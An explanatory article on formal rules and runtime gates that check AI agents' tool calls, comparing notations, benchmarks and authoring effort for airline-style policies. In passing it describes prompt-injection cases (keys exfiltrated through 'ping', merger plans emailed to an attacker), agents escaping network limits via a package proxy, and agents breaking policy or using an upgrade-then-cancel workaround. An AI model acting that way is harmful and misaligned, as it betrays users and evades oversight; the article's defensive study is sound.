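# Writing, deriving and maintaining formal specifications for AI agent actions

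## Agents, tool calls and formal rules

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are functions that other software makes available to it, such as looking up a booking, issuing a refund or deleting a file. While a chatbot's mistake only produces a wrong sentence, an agent can mistakenly cancel a ticket, which may be impossible to undo. Developers usually tell an agent what it may do by putting a policy document, a list of permissions and prohibitions in natural language, into the model's prompt. They then rely on the model to follow the policy, and much of the time it does. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) gave two models an airline's policy and counted the runs in which the model broke at least one requirement that a program could have checked. GPT-4o did so in 52% of runs and the later GPT-5 in 20%. In *Soteria*, He,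 Desai and colleagues (2026) used a different set of rules for the same airline and found that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 violated them in 18% of tasks.

The alternative is to write the policy as formal rules, constraints precise enough for a program to check, and to put that program, called the gate, between the model and its tools. The rules and the definitions they rely on are the specification. A gate enforces only what its specification contains, so the gate's value depends on how people write the specification and how they know it is right.

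### From proposed call to executed call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle an agent follows. The model receives text containing the user's request, the developer's instructions and the tool schemas, which list each tool's name, parameters and types in machine-readable form. Ordinary software then searches the model's text output for a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments, such as "cancel reservation" with the identifier RES123. If the software finds one, it runs the tool, appends the result to the model's input and prompts the model again. Otherwise, it sends the text to the user.

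The model never touches the booking database itself. The gate checks each proposed call after the software has read it and before the software runs the tool. It keeps a log of earlier calls with their arguments and results. When a new call arrives, the gate adds it provisionally to the log and tests whether the extended log still satisfies every rule. If it does, the call goes to the tool. Otherwise, the gate blocks the call and sends a message back to the model. When Agent-C, built by Kamath and colleagues, has access to the model's token probabilities, it checks calls during text generation, discards any that break a rule and has the model generate another. With commercial models behind a web interface, it has to prompt the model again.

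In computer security, the older term for such a component is "reference monitor". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, compares the model to a process that an operating system does not trust. The comparison is apt because the gate checks a call the same way whether the model is confused, manipulated by an attacker or pursuing aims of its own.

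### One airline rule

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents a test suite of simulated customer service, published with its policy documents. The airline policy forbids an agent to cancel a reservation if the passenger has flown any segment, and requires it to hand the customer to a human. If no segment has been flown, the agent may cancel on any of four grounds, one being that the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The policy warns that the cancellation tool does not check these conditions, so an agent that calls it on a flown reservation will get the cancellation. Hong and colleagues observed that agents can make this error.

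To enforce the rule, the gate needs the reservation's identifier and its flown status, meaning whether the passenger has flown any of it. The call's arguments include the identifier but not the status. A gate with read access to the booking database can look up the status when the agent makes the call. In the approach of He and colleagues, the gate uses only the log. It allows a cancellation if the log contains an earlier flown-status check on the same reservation and that check found nothing flown. The gate then needs no access to the database. A small drawback is that their rule accepts any earlier clean check, however long ago the agent made it.

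The check has to come after the agent has chosen the arguments and before the tool runs, since a cancellation may be irreversible. What the agent gets back from a block matters too. He and colleagues trace a session in which a customer asks to cancel RES123 and the agent, having looked up the reservation, tries to cancel at once. It receives an error that lists the actions open to it. It then runs the flown-status check, finds nothing flown, works out that the booking is 12 hours old, and cancels. (That session ran in a strict mode, where a plan verified beforehand fixes which calls are open at each step. In the system's ordinary mode the gate would have stopped the same call because the log held no flown-status check.)

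If the check had found a flown segment, every attempt to cancel would have failed, and the agent should have transferred the customer. The gate can refuse the cancellation, but it can't make the agent transfer the customer. When one call obliges the agent to make another later, the gate can only test at the end of the session whether the agent has done so, as both Soteria and Agent-C do.

### Kinds of rule

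The simplest rules constrain the arguments of a single call. For example, a refund must be a positive amount, and the person who asks to cancel a ticket must own it. Temporal rules constrain the order of calls, such as a rule that a shop's agent must authenticate a customer before it reads an order.

Data-flow rules limit where information may come from or go to. In the airline specification of He and colleagues, the amount in a refund call must derive from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so that the agent cannot invent a figure. Another data-flow rule might keep other passengers' details from the agent. Enforcing these rules requires tracking values through the system, which is difficult because the model processes everything in its input together. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, one can at present only assume that a model's output depends on all of its inputs,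 so every piece of data soon bears every label.

Some rules require the user's confirmation. Under the airline's policy, the agent must list the details of a change and obtain an explicit "yes" before updating the booking. Hong and colleagues prefer to have fixed code, rather than the model, ask the user, so that the check does not depend on the model's account of the user's answer.

Most requirements in existing policies seem to need only simple rules. Hong and colleagues examined the policies of three test suites, one of which they had to generate themselves, and judged that a program could enforce 93 of 126 requirements. Checks on arguments and tool schemas, together with fixed confirmation steps and reply templates, handled 95% of those 93. Only five needed temporal or data-flow rules. But that count depends on what information is available to the gate. None of the five came from the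 airline policy, so Hong and colleagues must have treated the flown-segment rule as a simple check, while He and colleagues, working from the log, wrote it as a temporal rule.

A predicate is a named yes-or-no condition that the gate can evaluate, such as "the user is authenticated" or "this payment method was used to pay for this order". The gate can evaluate some predicates from the log alone, but others require a small function, supplied by the tool's developer, that reads the tool's data without changing it.

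A tool contract states what must hold before a call (the precondition) and what holds after it (the postcondition). For a payment tool, the precondition might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and the postcondition might require a confirmation number. If a tool's result breaks its postcondition, He and colleagues stop the whole session, because the specification is wrong about the tool and conclusions drawn from that specification shouldn't be relied on.

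An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver takes a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data, decides whether any values make it true, and gives an example if some do. Suppose a procedure has one branch for bookings up to 24 hours old and another for older ones. The solver can prove that every booking age fits one of the branches, which no number of sample bookings would prove. Kamath and colleagues use a solver at run time, on a formula that combines the rules, the log and the proposed call. Ordinary code often works as well for checking one concrete call. Solvers are more useful for questions about every possible call, though they sometimes fail to finish on those.

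### What the gate guarantees

No executed call breaks the rules as written, provided that every call passes through the gate, the facts the gate uses are true, and the gate's own code is correct. The last condition is a reason to keep that code small.

It is hard to ensure that a gate checks every call. The coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before many shell commands that could send data out, but it exempted "ping", a command for testing connections. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that an attacker's instructions hidden in a file could make the agent read secret keys and send them out through the address lookup that "ping" performs. The same paper discusses the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had restricted direct network connections, but a shared service for downloading software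 packages could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. A gate also needs accurate data. If the tool that reports whether a flight has been flown uses yesterday's data, even a flawless gate can still approve a cancellation it should have stopped.

Checking an agent's actions against formal rules does not show that the rules are complete or correct. The shop in τ²-bench allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues' version of that rule tests whether the payment argument contains the text "gift_card". A made-up gift card number containing that text would pass, and only the refund tool could then catch the error. He and colleagues report correcting some wrongly encoded rules and adding missing ones while auditing their results.

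Soteria achieved 100% conformance on every model and test suite, and Hong and colleagues' gate reduced violations to zero. Both evaluations scored the agents with the same rules that the gates enforced, so the results show that the gates work, but not whether the agents obeyed the airline's policy. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the agent does without a tool, such as telling a customer that a refund is on its way when it isn't.

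### Two sources of rules and two kinds of error

Rules come either from a standing policy document or from a single user's request. The airline's policy holds for every customer, so it can be formalized once, reviewed and reused. A request adds limits that no standing policy can contain. For example, a user who asks an agent to cancel RES123 has not given it permission to cancel a second reservation, even if the airline would allow that because the second reservation was booked an hour ago.

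Traditional software had less need of such limits because a phone app does a fixed set of things, and its developer can list the permissions in advance. An agent gets its task in a sentence, and the task may change halfway through, so the user or a model must write rules on the spot. Hong and colleagues are sceptical of both options, since a model that writes the rules brings back the unreliability that the gate was meant to remove, and few users will state their wishes in formal notation. They prefer standing rules for agents with a narrow job, which is reasonable for an airline desk but leaves general-purpose assistants without much protection.

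A specification from either source can over-block, refusing a tool call that the policy allows, or under-block, allowing one that the policy forbids. Soteria's strict mode over-blocks mildly when a customer wants one reservation cancelled and another looked up. If the agent tries the lookup when the plan has reached the cancellation, the system refuses a harmless read. A flown-segment rule that checked only the first flight of a trip would under-block whenever that flight's record was wrong or missing but a later flight was recorded as flown.

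Under-blocking is harder to notice than over-blocking, because the call succeeds and no error appears. Over-blocking leaves work unfinished. A gate that refused every call would satisfy the guarantee, so conformance figures mean little without completion figures. The completion figures are mostly encouraging. In Hong and colleagues' airline tests, the gate raised GPT-4o's success rate from 36% to 48% and GPT-5's from 68% to 70%, though neither difference was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error message helps the agent find a permitted route. On Toolathlon, a suite of long tasks with files and documents, completion fell. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of tasks without a gate and 18.6% under Soteria. Many of the ungated completions had broken rules, and the totals do not include the number of permitted calls that Soteria also refused.

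### Three test suites

τ²-bench puts an agent in conversation with a customer whom another language model plays, under a written policy and with tools that read and change a database. Barres and colleagues list 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, besides a telecom section. The airline and retail scores rest largely on whether the database ends in the right state, so an agent can skip a required check and still pass: GPT-5.4-mini completed 48% of the airline tasks in He and colleagues' tests but only 34% without a violation. The tasks have also changed over time. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training language models that uses the suite, notes more than 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks in the latest release, which makes scores from different releases hard to compare.

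AgentDojo tests agents against malicious instructions that an attacker has planted in the data their tools return. The agent works on an ordinary user request in a setting such as e-mail, banking or travel. The suite records separately whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

MedAgentBench has 300 tasks in electronic medical records, such as checking a patient's data or ordering medication. It came without a security policy, and none of its tasks gives the agent a reason to break one. Hong and colleagues therefore had language models generate a policy of 88 requirements, which makes the benchmark a weaker guide than τ²-bench to what a hospital would require.

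## What an author has to write

The ban on cancelling a partly flown reservation takes a few lines in most proposed notations. But those lines depend on code that works out whether the passenger has flown, a log that records the answer, and a message telling the agent what to do when a cancellation is blocked. The airline's policy staff can supply only some of this.

### The parts and who can supply them

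| Part | In the case of the flown-segment rule | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool contract | The cancellation tool needs an existing reservation and returns it with the status "cancelled" | The tool's developer |
| Predicate and its code | "No segment flown", with a function that works this out from flight data | The policy's owner for the meaning, a developer for the code |
| Recorded facts | Earlier calls with their arguments and results | The engineer who connects the gate to the agent |
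| Labels on data | None here; other rules need "private" or "untrusted" | The owner of the data |
| Rule | No cancellation without a clean check | The policy's owner, with someone who knows the notation |
| Exceptions | None here, but four grounds for cancelling an unflown ticket | The policy's owner |
| Block message | "Run the flown-status check first" | The agent's developer |

A tool schema gives the author names and types. For the rest of a tool contract, the author has to read the tool's documentation or code, or ask its developer. Postconditions matter most when software reasons about calls that the agent has not made yet. In work by He and colleagues, a program verifies an agent's whole plan in advance, and the postcondition is its only information about a tool's future result. *LEANGUARD* (2026) covers 199 tools in seven domains with a different kind of contract, which consists of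 the argument schema and the call's effects, such as reading a record or placing a trade. The same policy template can serve every domain because its rules refer to effects, not individual tools.

Someone has to decide exactly when a predicate such as "the user has confirmed" is true. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) includes rules for the τ²-bench airline that accept a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation before the call, without tying it to a reservation. A "yes" to an extra bag would therefore also satisfy the confirmation rule for a later cancellation. The paper's rules for the shop are stricter and accept an old confirmation only if it was for the same order and the agent's proposal matched the arguments of the new call.

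A policy can require many of these decisions. The software in *Think Before You Act* (2026) turned the airline policy into 86 yes-or-no questions about the six tools that change data, 12 to 21 per tool. The software needs the policy, the schemas and a recorded result from each lookup tool, which shows the format of the data that the tool returns.

Ordinary code can check the condition "no segment flown" against flight records. "The customer is cancelling for health reasons" is harder to check because the evidence is in the conversation. Palumbo and colleagues let a predicate call a language model for such judgements. In one of their case studies, a model decides whether a reply about someone's availability reveals why that person is busy. They acknowledge that every disclosure the model misses is a privacy breach and that nobody knows the error rate under attack.

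The gate also needs a record of what has happened. Palumbo and colleagues divide recorded facts into events (messages, calls and results), dependencies between events, and facts about the organization, such as users' roles. The details to record depend on the rules. In their shop policy, a successful change to an order's items rules out further changes but a failed attempt does not, so the log has to include outcomes as well as calls. If the engineer records dependencies that don't exist, the gate blocks more than it should, and if the engineer misses some, no rule can take that part of the history into account.

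Labels have to come from people who know the data. In another of their experiments, an agent read a document in which an attacker had planted instructions to send out secret merger plans. GPT-4.1-mini e-mailed the plans to the attacker in all five trials without a gate, but never did so with a gate. One of the policies they tested blocks an external e-mail if both untrusted and sensitive data have reached the agent. If nobody had labelled the merger plans as sensitive, that policy alone would not have stopped the e-mail.

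Exceptions can take more work to specify than the rule. A customer with an unflown ticket can cancel on any of four grounds, and the author has to define each. The insurance ground covers only some reasons, such as health and weather. Palumbo and colleagues look for the customer's reason in the conversation, while the formula of He and colleagues accepts any insured reservation.

An ungated agent described by He and colleagues upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, which they regard as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But their formula accepts any earlier lookup that shows a business-class cabin as a ground for cancellation, so an agent could upgrade the reservation, look it up again, run the flown-status check and cancel without breaking either of their two cancellation rules. When Palumbo and colleagues decide who may receive compensation, they use the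 cabin as it was before any change, and the same precaution would work for cancellations.

The message after a block should name the broken rule and a permitted next step, as the one in He and colleagues' system does. Palumbo and colleagues tested a group of agents that had to obtain approval before querying the US Food and Drug Administration's drug-label database. A gate enforcing this rule blocked 40 calls in 15 runs, and each time the message named the approval tool. The agents recovered and answered correctly in all 15 runs, though the average run took 67 seconds, compared with 59 without the gate. If no permitted step exists, the message should make that clear so that the agent doesn't keep trying.

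### One rule in six notations

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, propose a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. In that language, the flown-segment rule would be:

```
rule @flown_segment
trigger cancel_reservation
check
    !clean_flown_check
enforce
    stop
end
```

The word after "@" is the rule's name. The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here the moment before the agent cancels. The exclamation mark means "not", so the condition holds when no clean flown-status check is on record, and "stop" then terminates the action. Instead of "stop", the author could have the user inspect the call, have a language model re-examine it, or run a different action chosen beforehand. Wang and colleagues give the example of a payment agent that needs the user's approval for any transfer to someone outside the family.

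AgentSpec rules are easy to read, partly because the language leaves so much out. Its grammar has no syntax for referring to an earlier call or matching two reservation numbers. The author therefore has to write most of the rule in ordinary code, as "clean_flown_check", which searches the history for a check on the right reservation.

He and colleagues put the history into the rule itself, as a formula of first-order logic:

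∀ c : Cancel. ∃ c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.r = true

In the formula, ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ≺ means "came before" and ∧ means "and". The variable c is a call to the cancellation tool, c′ is a call to the flown-status tool, "rid" is the reservation number given to a call, and "r" is the call's result. The formula requires that, before every cancellation, the agent has checked the same reservation and received the result "true", meaning that nothing was flown.

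This rule is simplified. In He and colleagues' full list, the flown-status tool takes flights instead of a reservation number, so the rule is longer. It requires the agent to have looked up the reservation and run a clean check on all the flights that the lookup returned. If the author accepted a partial match, an agent could check one flight out of three and then cancel.

Agent-C, the system of Kamath and colleagues, has a construct for this common pattern:

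```
before(
    cancel_reservation(reservation_id = r), True,
    f: check_no_flown(reservation_id = r),
    output(f) == true
)
```

The rule restricts the call on the second line, and "True" means that the restriction always applies. The label f stands for the required earlier call, and "output(f)" stands for its result. Because r appears in both calls, they must concern the same reservation. Agent-C translates such rules into first-order logic for its SMT solver.

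The language also has a "state" function, which reads a tool's current data. A precondition such as "state(no_segment_flown(r)) == true" would replace the agent's own check with a direct lookup, but the airline would have to write the function behind it.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use linear temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, together with an SMT solver for arguments. In their notation the rule would be:

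¬cancelled(r) W checked_unflown(r)

The sign ¬ means "not" and W means "weak until". The agent must not cancel reservation r until a check has found it unflown, and if that never happens, the agent must never cancel it. The operator G means "at every point from here on", and F means "at some point before the end".

Linear temporal logic describes only events that either occur or don't, so it can't compare amounts or dates. Anand and colleagues check such conditions with the solver, which handles text and whole numbers. In their example of a company's travel manual, the solver permits a business-class booking only if the agent has established an urgent reason and found no economy seat. The solver can also search for arguments that would be allowed, so the gate can suggest a correction. Some tool results are free text, and a language model has to translate them into events before the gate can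 use them. If that model misreads a result, the gate can make a wrong decision even when the rule is correct.

Palumbo and colleagues write their rules in Datalog, a language from database research. With shortened names, their flown-segment rule is:

```
Deny(a) :- Cancels(a, r), HasFlownSegment(r).
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and", so the gate denies a proposed call a if a cancels reservation r and r has a flown segment. The author also has to write rules or code that derive "HasFlownSegment" from recorded results. Datalog evaluation over a finite set of facts always finishes and always gives the same answer, and a gate needs both.

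AWS's *Policy Overview* describes a commercial gate from Amazon's cloud business. It uses Cedar, a language for access rules of the kind that decide which employee may open which file:

```
permit (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Airline__cancel_reservation",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"airline-gateway"
)
when {
    context has flown_status &&
    context.flown_status == "none"
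};
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is the tool, and the resource is the gateway that the agent's calls pass through. "==" means "equals", and "&&" means "and". The rule permits a cancellation if the request contains a flown status and that status is "none".

A request in this service contains the details of the user's login and the arguments of the current call, but no earlier calls, so the flown status would be missing. Adding it to the tool's arguments would defeat the purpose, because the agent would then fill it in. A trusted component outside the agent has to look up the status and put it into the request. Cedar can then apply the rule reliably, but the airline has to build its own system to track history.

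### Sums, data flow and later duties

The flown-segment rule needs only one earlier call, but some rules need a total. The example policy from AWS permits refunds below $500, and since Cedar evaluates each request separately, two refunds of $450 would both pass. Datalog can add up values from several events, and Palumbo and colleagues use this to stop a coding agent from making further edits once more than 1,000 lines of its changes are waiting for a security scan. The formulas published by He and colleagues can count items within a single call, such as the gift cards used for a booking, but none of the 98 adds up amounts across calls. An author who uses a notation without sums has to compute the total in code and supply it as a fact.

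Rules about time are similarly difficult to write. Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so an author who wants to limit refunds per hour has to track timestamps. AWS's service can't compare dates, so a condition like "booked within the last 24 hours" has to be passed in as a number of hours or as a yes or no.

He and colleagues add an arrow to their formulas to express data flow. The expression c′.r ⇝ c.amount means that the amount in call c derives from the result of call c′. To evaluate it, the gate needs a record of which inputs contributed to each value. The 24 airline rules in their tests compare values instead of using the arrow. For example, the reservation number in a cancellation must equal one that the agent has looked up. Comparing values is much simpler and probably good enough for identifiers, but it is weaker evidence for amounts, since a made-up figure can be right by chance.

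Datalog can follow data through any number of steps, because a rule may refer to itself:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. These two rules are enough to trace a web page's influence through a summary, then a message to another agent, then an e-mail. But because a model's output counts as depending on all its inputs, one untrusted page taints every later call.

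Palumbo and colleagues measured how policies affect attack success and task completion on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent. They ran each policy with and without a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. With that defence alone, the agent completed 83.7% of user tasks when no attack was present, and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. Adding a policy that blocked any consequential call after the agent had read untrusted content cut successful attacks to 0.6%, but the agent then completed only 33.2% of tasks. A second policy checked where individual arguments came from. For instance, it allowed an e-mail after the agent had read an untrusted page if the user had supplied the address. With that policy and the repeated request, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks. The finer rules recovered more than half of the lost tasks, but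 their author also has to decide which sources count as trusted and keep a list of known recipients.

Anand and colleagues use the operator F to write duties to act later. If the user wants a trip booked, a booking must succeed before the session ends. Ending the session is a call in their system, and the gate blocks that call until the agent has fulfilled every duty. The specification writer then has to allow for failure, because an agent that can't find a seat on any flight would otherwise never be allowed to stop.

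An author can often turn a later duty into a condition on a later call. Palumbo and colleagues want every code change scanned for security problems, so their rule blocks the agent from publishing code until every edit has been followed by a passing scan. This works only if some later call depends on the duty, and an airline agent that has refused a cancellation may have no further calls to make. In AgentSpec, the end of the agent's task can trigger a rule that runs an action the author chose, so the gate could transfer the customer to a human itself. Cedar cannot express a later duty.

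### Forgotten rules and missing facts

Cedar blocks a call if no rule applies to it, which is called default-deny. The author writes rules that permit calls, and a "forbid" rule overrides any permit. AgentSpec and Soteria, the system of He and colleagues, are default-allow, so a call goes through unless a rule stops it. Palumbo and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever deploys their gate.

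The choice between default-deny and default-allow determines what happens when the author forgets something. If a default-deny specification omits checked baggage, the gate refuses a customer's request for an extra bag, and eventually someone complains. If a default-allow specification omits the rule against cancelling flown reservations, agents cancel them, and the airline may not find out until it audits its refunds. Default-deny therefore requires a complete list of legitimate actions, while default-allow requires a complete list of harmful ones. AWS's gate has a mode that records decisions without enforcing them, so authors can find missing permits before they affect customers.

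An airline desk has a short list of legitimate actions. According to *NOMOS* (2026), τ²-bench has six airline tools and seven retail tools that change data. *Think Before You Act* has one allow rule for each of these tools. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) instead allows the same six airline tools by default and has 16 deny rules. A general-purpose assistant has far more legitimate actions, so under default-deny its users would constantly run into missing permits. *LEANGUARD* nonetheless uses a strict default-deny design for its seven domains. Every effect of a call needs an exact grant, and sensitive changes also need an independent review and a fresh, single-use confirmation.

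Default-deny blocks tools and actions that the author never thought about, but it doesn't help against a permit that is too broad. If the author permits cancellations and leaves out the flown-segment condition, the gate will allow an agent to cancel a flown reservation under either design.

An author can also build a local default-deny into a specification that otherwise allows everything. The shop's agent, for example, must authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The specification by He and colleagues enforces this with six rules, one for each tool that changes an order. Palumbo and colleagues use a single rule that denies every call before authentication, except calls to a short list of exempt tools. If the shop added a tool for changing delivery dates, only the single rule would cover it.

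The same difference appears inside individual rules when a fact is missing. He and colleagues wrote the flown-segment rule as a precondition that lets the agent cancel only if a check has found nothing flown. The Datalog version prohibits cancelling if the reservation has a flown segment. The two versions agree when the status is on record. If the agent never checked, the precondition fails and the gate blocks the call. Under the prohibition, the gate doesn't block the call, because Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, including the existence of a flown segment.

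Palumbo and colleagues' rule on the grounds for cancellation has the same gap, since it applies only after the agent has looked up the reservation. They close it by also requiring the agent to look up the reservation before cancelling. This requirement is enough for the flown-segment rule only if the lookup also provides the flight's status.

Their AgentDojo policy needed a similar repair. One rule denies a call influenced by untrusted data if the call has a destination that no trusted source supplied. A call with an empty destination field would have passed, so they added a rule that denies those calls.

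Both forms are easy to write in temporal logic. The prohibition would be G(found_flown(r) → G ¬cancelled(r)), where the arrow means "implies". It says that once a check has found a flown segment, the agent may never cancel that reservation. Anand and colleagues use both forms for their travel manual. The agent must check the distance before it books anything, and if the distance is under 500 km, it may not book a flight. With the prohibition alone, an agent that never checked the distance could book a short flight.

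Preconditions are safer for actions that the airline can't undo, but the gate then depends on the source of the fact. If the flown-status tool stops working, a precondition blocks every cancellation, even for customers who booked an hour ago and are entitled to cancel.

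## How much work it is, and how proposals account for it

### A few hours per domain

Published figures for how long it takes to write a specification are rare. He et al. report "a few hours" for each of the three test suites in their evaluation. The work produced 24 rules for the τ²-bench airline, 33 for the τ²-bench shop and 41 for Toolathlon. If "a few" means four, an airline rule took ten minutes on average and a Toolathlon rule about six.

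A language model drafted the tool contracts and rules from the policy document and the tool definitions, including the programmers' comments explaining each tool. He and colleagues then went through the policy clause by clause, looking for enforceable rules about changing data that the draft had missed, and wrote those by hand. Reading the policy and checking the draft took most of the time, so a better drafting model would save time only if people trusted it enough to check less.

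A company should probably expect to spend longer, because he and his colleagues work on formal verification and started from finished policy documents. They don't say how long they spent on the rules they later corrected or added. Their estimate also seems to leave out the library of standard procedures, such as cancelling a reservation, that Soteria assembles into plans. A model helped write those procedures too, and a verifier had to check them repeatedly.

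Three other papers give even less evidence on authoring time than the one sentence from He and colleagues. Hong and colleagues say most of their checks need little engineering effort, but they did not time the work. A cost comparison in *NOMOS* lists "engineer time", without a number, for 16 hand-written airline rules, and $1.02 for the model calls that drafted a rival set. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, want to minimize human effort but have not yet measured it.

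The benefits are better documented. He and colleagues compared Soteria with an ungated agent and three other safeguards on 207 tasks, with four models. On average, Soteria's success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria succeeded in 88% of airline tasks and 90% of shop tasks, against 56% and 47% for the best alternatives. On Toolathlon, it succeeded in only 19% of tasks with the same model, against 12% for the best alternative. Soteria never broke a rule, while no alternative exceeded 93% conformance.

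A task counts as a success here only if the agent completes it without breaking any rule in the specification. The gate enforces the same rules, so by construction it raises the success rate as well as conformance. In He and colleagues' breakdown for Gemini 3 Flash on the airline tasks, the agent completed 62% of tasks with verified plans but no gate, but it broke rules in some of them, so its success rate was 38%. Adding the gate eliminated the violations and raised the success rate by 24 points to 62%, although the agent completed no more tasks than before. That gain is worth little unless the rules match the airline's policy.

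Opus's completion rate, as scored by the test suite, rose from 64% to 88% on the airline tasks and from 54% to 90% on the shop tasks. He and colleagues attribute the gain in the shop to the plans. Without a plan, Opus often gathered everything it needed for an exchange and then handed the customer to a human.

A cheaper gate can apply the same rules without using plans. He and colleagues translated their Soteria specification into AgentSpec's format and ran both systems five times on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing Soteria fewer attempts at each plan than in the main test. Soteria succeeded in 50.8% of tasks, AgentSpec in 48.0% and the ungated agent in 35.2%. The gap between Soteria and AgentSpec is within the margin of error, so most of the improvement seems to have come from having the rules, though AgentSpec still let through about four violations per run. In the main test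 with the same model, Soteria cost 12.5 cents per airline task, compared with 3.1 cents for the ungated agent.

### How much of a policy a program can enforce

Writing rules quickly is of little use if only a small part of a policy can become rules. Hong and colleagues found 80 test suites, published between January 2022 and March 2026, that measure the security or safety of tool-calling agents. Of these, 49 give the agent no policy. In AgentHarm, for example, the agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport but is never told to put safety before the user's request. Another 19 set only goals with undefined terms, such as refusing "anything unsafe", and five gave too little information to classify. Only seven contain requirements that can be checked from the agent's actions, and in two of those, each requirement applies only to a single task.

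If there is no policy, someone has to write one before anyone can formalize it. Hong and colleagues first planned to infer policies for 20 suites from how each suite scores its tasks, but they gave up because tasks often contradicted each other. In one task in CRMArena-Pro, a suite about managing customer relations, the agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer counts as a qualified lead. In another, it is supposed to answer almost the same question, and no rule can satisfy both tasks. A company whose staff have decided similar cases differently would have the same problem, and an engineer can't resolve it without a decision from the policy's owner.

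In the end they analysed two suites with written policies, τ²-bench and CAR-bench (which tests an in-car voice assistant), and the generated policy for MedAgentBench.

| Test suite | Requirements on the agent | Enforceable by a program | Share of the enforceable ones that need only a check on the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 51 | 42 | 81% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 65% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 47% |

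The rows add up to the 93 of 126 requirements mentioned earlier. The τ²-bench policy has 120 sentences, but 69 of them only give information or call for something outside the agent's control, so an author reads more than two sentences for every requirement.

Hong and colleagues found four recurring kinds of requirement among the 33 that a program could not enforce. Some govern tone, such as a medical assistant's duty to stay neutral. Others forbid the agent to make up information. A third kind sets the order of a conversation, such as requiring an agent taking a booking to ask about the customer before asking about the trip. The fourth kind needs common sense. For example, the airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, so someone has to judge what counts as asking.

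Rewording can make some of these enforceable. A developer could split a booking into stages, so that the agent handling the trip starts only once another agent has the customer's details. For compensation, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can check that easily, but unless the agent tells customers what to type, the check would also block requests it should allow, such as "I'd like compensation for the delay".

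A simple check can also require knowledge that an engineer doesn't have. Hong and colleagues put only 23 of the 34 enforceable medical requirements into their gate. The test suite already enforced one, and the other ten needed a medical expert, for example to say which dosage units are appropriate for which drug. Comparing a unit with a list takes a line of code, but compiling the list for every drug a hospital uses could take much longer than a few hours.

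Other checks required changes to the tools. The airline's cancellation tool takes only a ticket number, so Hong and colleagues added a user number, which the agent fills in and the gate compares with the ticket owner's. Six of 16 airline tools and six of eight medical tools needed extra arguments like this. An agent could pass this check by copying the owner's number from the reservation, even if the customer in the conversation is someone else. A stricter check would take the number from the customer's login, which someone would have to connect to the gate.

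The gate did not reduce task success on any of the three suites. Besides the small airline gains, GPT-5's success rate rose from 59% to 72% on CAR-bench and from 59% to 67% on MedAgentBench. The medical gain is smaller when compared with the suite's original design, where the agent composes its own database requests. The ungated agent reached 64% in that design, and the difference between 64% and 67% could be chance. Without a gate, GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable requirement in 21% of CAR-bench tasks. It did so in 62% to 78% of medical tasks where the simulated user tried to manipulate it, depending on the tools.

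Hong and colleagues regard their overall figure of 74% enforceable as a lower bound, because they may have missed some methods of enforcement. For an ordinary company, the figure is more likely to be too high, because they chose two of the policies for their verifiable requirements and asked a model to write verifiable rules for part of the third. A policy written for human staff may leave far more to judgement. The sample is also narrow, since four of the five suites with verifiable rules for the whole agent concern customer service. No medical expert reviewed the medical policy. Each run cost about $80, which limited the number of models and repetitions, so the tests could detect only large effects.

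### Spreading the cost over many tasks

Proposals usually treat writing a specification as work a company does once. He et al. reuse one specification for every task in a domain, and *NOMOS* counts preparation once per version of the policy. Whether this makes the work per task negligible depends on how many tasks the agent handles.

Suppose a specification takes 4 hours to set up and 1 hour a month to maintain, or 16 hours over the first year. If the agent handles 1,000 tasks a month, that is about 5 seconds of work per task. At 10 tasks a month, it is 8 minutes per task. The second row of the table assumes that He and colleagues' figure is far too low for a real company and that setup takes 40 hours.

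| Set-up time | Work per task at 1,000 tasks a month | Work per task at 10 tasks a month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 5 seconds | 8 minutes |
| 40 hours | 16 seconds | 26 minutes |

For a busy airline desk, even a tenfold error in the set-up time hardly matters. Upkeep matters more because it makes up 12 of the 16 hours in the first case, and one hour a month is a guess.

If an agent is rarely used, a person can approve each action instead. If reviewing a proposed cancellation takes 30 seconds, 16 hours is enough for 1,920 reviews, or 160 a month for a year. Below that volume, approval by hand takes less time than writing and maintaining rules. It may be less reliable, though, because people who see too many approval requests stop reading them, as Doshi and colleagues point out.

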